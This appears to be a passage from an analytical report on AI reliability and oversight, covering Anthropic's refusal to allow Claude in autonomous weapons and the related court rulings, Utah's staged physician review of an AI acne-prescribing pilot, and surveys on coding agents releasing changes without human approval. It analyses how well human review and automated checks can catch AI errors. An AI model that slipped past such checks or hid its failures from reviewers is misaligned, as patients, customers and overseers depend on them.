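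Anthropic's objection to fully autonomous weapons is based on evidence, so it should lapse if the evidence changes, but improvement on ordinary tasks would not be enough. By the rule of three, showing that a weapon chooses the wrong target less than once in 10,000 decisions would take about 30,000 representative trials without an error. An enemy who changes uniforms or tactics could soon make those trials unrepresentative. Amodei also said that such weapons need oversight and guardrails that do not yet exist. Better accuracy alone would not supply these. The most persuasive criticism is the narrower one that the statement sets no standard for "reliable enough", so the Pentagon could not know when Anthropic would withdraw its objection.

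### Where the weapons dispute stands

After Anthropic refused, Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws. In August 2026, Judge Rita Lin in California struck down the designation under one law and found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism. She also noted that the Pentagon is free to choose its supplier. On 25 September, the appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one.

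The majority held that the second law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", so the company's good intentions did not matter. In dissent, Judge Karen Henderson argued that the law targets deceptive or subversive acts and was not meant to cover a contractor that openly enforces restrictions on how customers use its product. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes both opinions.

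On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court had not decided by late November, when Morse (2026) predicted that it would probably agree, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* For now, the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude stands. The courts have ruled on retaliation, fair procedure and the meaning of "supply chain risk", but not on whether any current model is reliable enough to choose targets.

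### Acne prescriptions in Utah

Utah was more permissive with a much less dangerous task. Becker's Hospital Review reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (October 2026) that a system from Nolla Health is allowed to prescribe acne treatments to new patients without a doctor's visit. It can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. Utah already allowed another company's AI to renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common medications, but a clinician had originally chosen the drug.

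Oversight of the acne system loosens in stages. Physicians approve every prescription for the first 100 patients before it takes effect, review the decisions for patients 101 to 500 afterwards, and then check a weekly sample. The true error rate determines how much the first two stages can reveal.

| True error rate | Chance of at least one error in 100 patients | Chance of at least one error in 500 patients |
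|---|---|---|
| 5% | 99.4% | Over 99.9% |
| 1% | 63% | 99.3% |
| 0.1% | 9.5% | 39% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 5% |

The first 100 patients are enough to expose a bad system. If the state stopped the pilot after three or more errors among them, it would stop a system that errs on 5% of patients 88% of the time, and one that errs on 1% only 8% of the time. But 100 patients can't reliably separate an error rate of 1% from one of 0.1%. If the reviewers found no errors in all 500 patients, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.6%.

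That limit assumes that reviewers notice every error. If Utah's reviewers caught only 30% of errors, about the same share as the physicians in the study by Biro and colleagues, finding no errors among 500 patients would rule out only error rates above about 2%. Reviewers may also count a reasonable choice as an error, since two doctors can prefer different treatments for the same skin condition.

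The system's error rate is even harder to measure for rare kinds of patient. Suppose 2% of applicants have another condition that resembles acne. The first 500 patients would include about ten of them. Even if the system decided all ten cases correctly, its error rate for that group could still be as high as 26%. The pilot also cannot easily show that the system is better than doctors. Even if the state had equally good records for 500 patients treated in person, the difference between five errors by the AI and ten by the doctors could easily be due to chance.

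For the first 100 cases, a physician approves each prescription and can stop a wrong one. For the next 400, the review comes later, so if the error rate is 1%, about four patients will receive a wrong prescription before anyone reviews it. Utah can accept this more easily for a skin cream than for a heart drug, because the short list of treatments limits the harm most errors can do.

The weekly sample serves mainly to detect changes, and how quickly it does so depends on its size. Suppose the system treats 1,000 patients a week, a physician checks 20 of them, and a faulty update raises the error rate to 1%. The first week's sample would have an 18% chance of containing an error. After four weeks the chance would be 55%, and about 40 patients would have received a wrong prescription. If the system treated 10,000 patients a week, a sample of 20 would have the same chance of catching the fault,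 but about 400 patients would have received a wrong prescription in those four weeks. A sample that is large enough for a pilot may therefore be too small for a popular service.

### Letting coding agents release their own changes

Software companies have faced a similar choice about when to stop checking everything. Before a change reaches customers, a company can run automated checks, have a person approve it, or do both. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports two surveys by the technology publication VentureBeat. In July 2026, 75% of respondents at organisations with autonomous agents said they already let some changes go live on automated checks alone, or were preparing to within a year. In August, 56% said so.

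These percentages combine current practice with plans. In August, 32% of these respondents already allowed such releases for particular low-risk agents or changes, and another 24% were working towards it. The share who expected to keep human review for the foreseeable future rose from 20% in July to 42% in August. The figures suggest that companies became more cautious about what to permit next, but they don't show that many withdrew permission they had already given.

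The fall may also reflect who answered more than a change in the industry. Each survey drew on a different group of VentureBeat readers and panel members who chose to take part. Only about 118 of the 140 people in the August survey worked at organisations that use autonomous agents, so the 56% would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points even in a random sample. The August group included more people with the final say over AI purchases, but this does not explain the fall, because the share fell among those people too, from 88% to 61%. The surveys do not explain why opinions changed.

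One likely concern is that automated checks miss errors. Among respondents whose organisations test AI systems before release, 61% said at least one system had passed the tests and then caused a failure for customers in the previous year. A company that releases more changes is more likely to have seen a failure, even if its checks are just as good, so the 61% is not a failure rate.

Companies kept using automated checks, and the share using OpenAI's evaluation tools rose from 31% to 59% between the two surveys. Having software look for errors while a person makes the final decision is sensible if the two catch different mistakes. But the benefit may be small, since the programmers tested by Dissanayake and colleagues fixed only 39% of the errors that automated checks had missed. If a company can reverse a change in a minute, releasing it to a few customers first may prevent more harm than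 requiring another approval.

### Decisions made before anyone had measured the errors

Published error rates did not decide any of these cases. The industrial agencies and Anthropic both judged the possible harm too great for systems whose rare failures nobody could measure well. That can be a sound reason to refuse a use, but without a stated standard, developers have nothing to aim for. The agencies' advice on thresholds for returning to conventional automation is more precise, because a plant has to measure an AI system's performance to apply it.

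Utah and the software companies allowed these uses while evidence was still accumulating. They could do so because they limited the harm in other ways, such as by keeping the list of treatments short or allowing only low-risk changes. The case for allowing the use depends partly on those limits. If Utah added stronger drugs to the list, 500 successful acne prescriptions would be little evidence that the system could prescribe those drugs safely.
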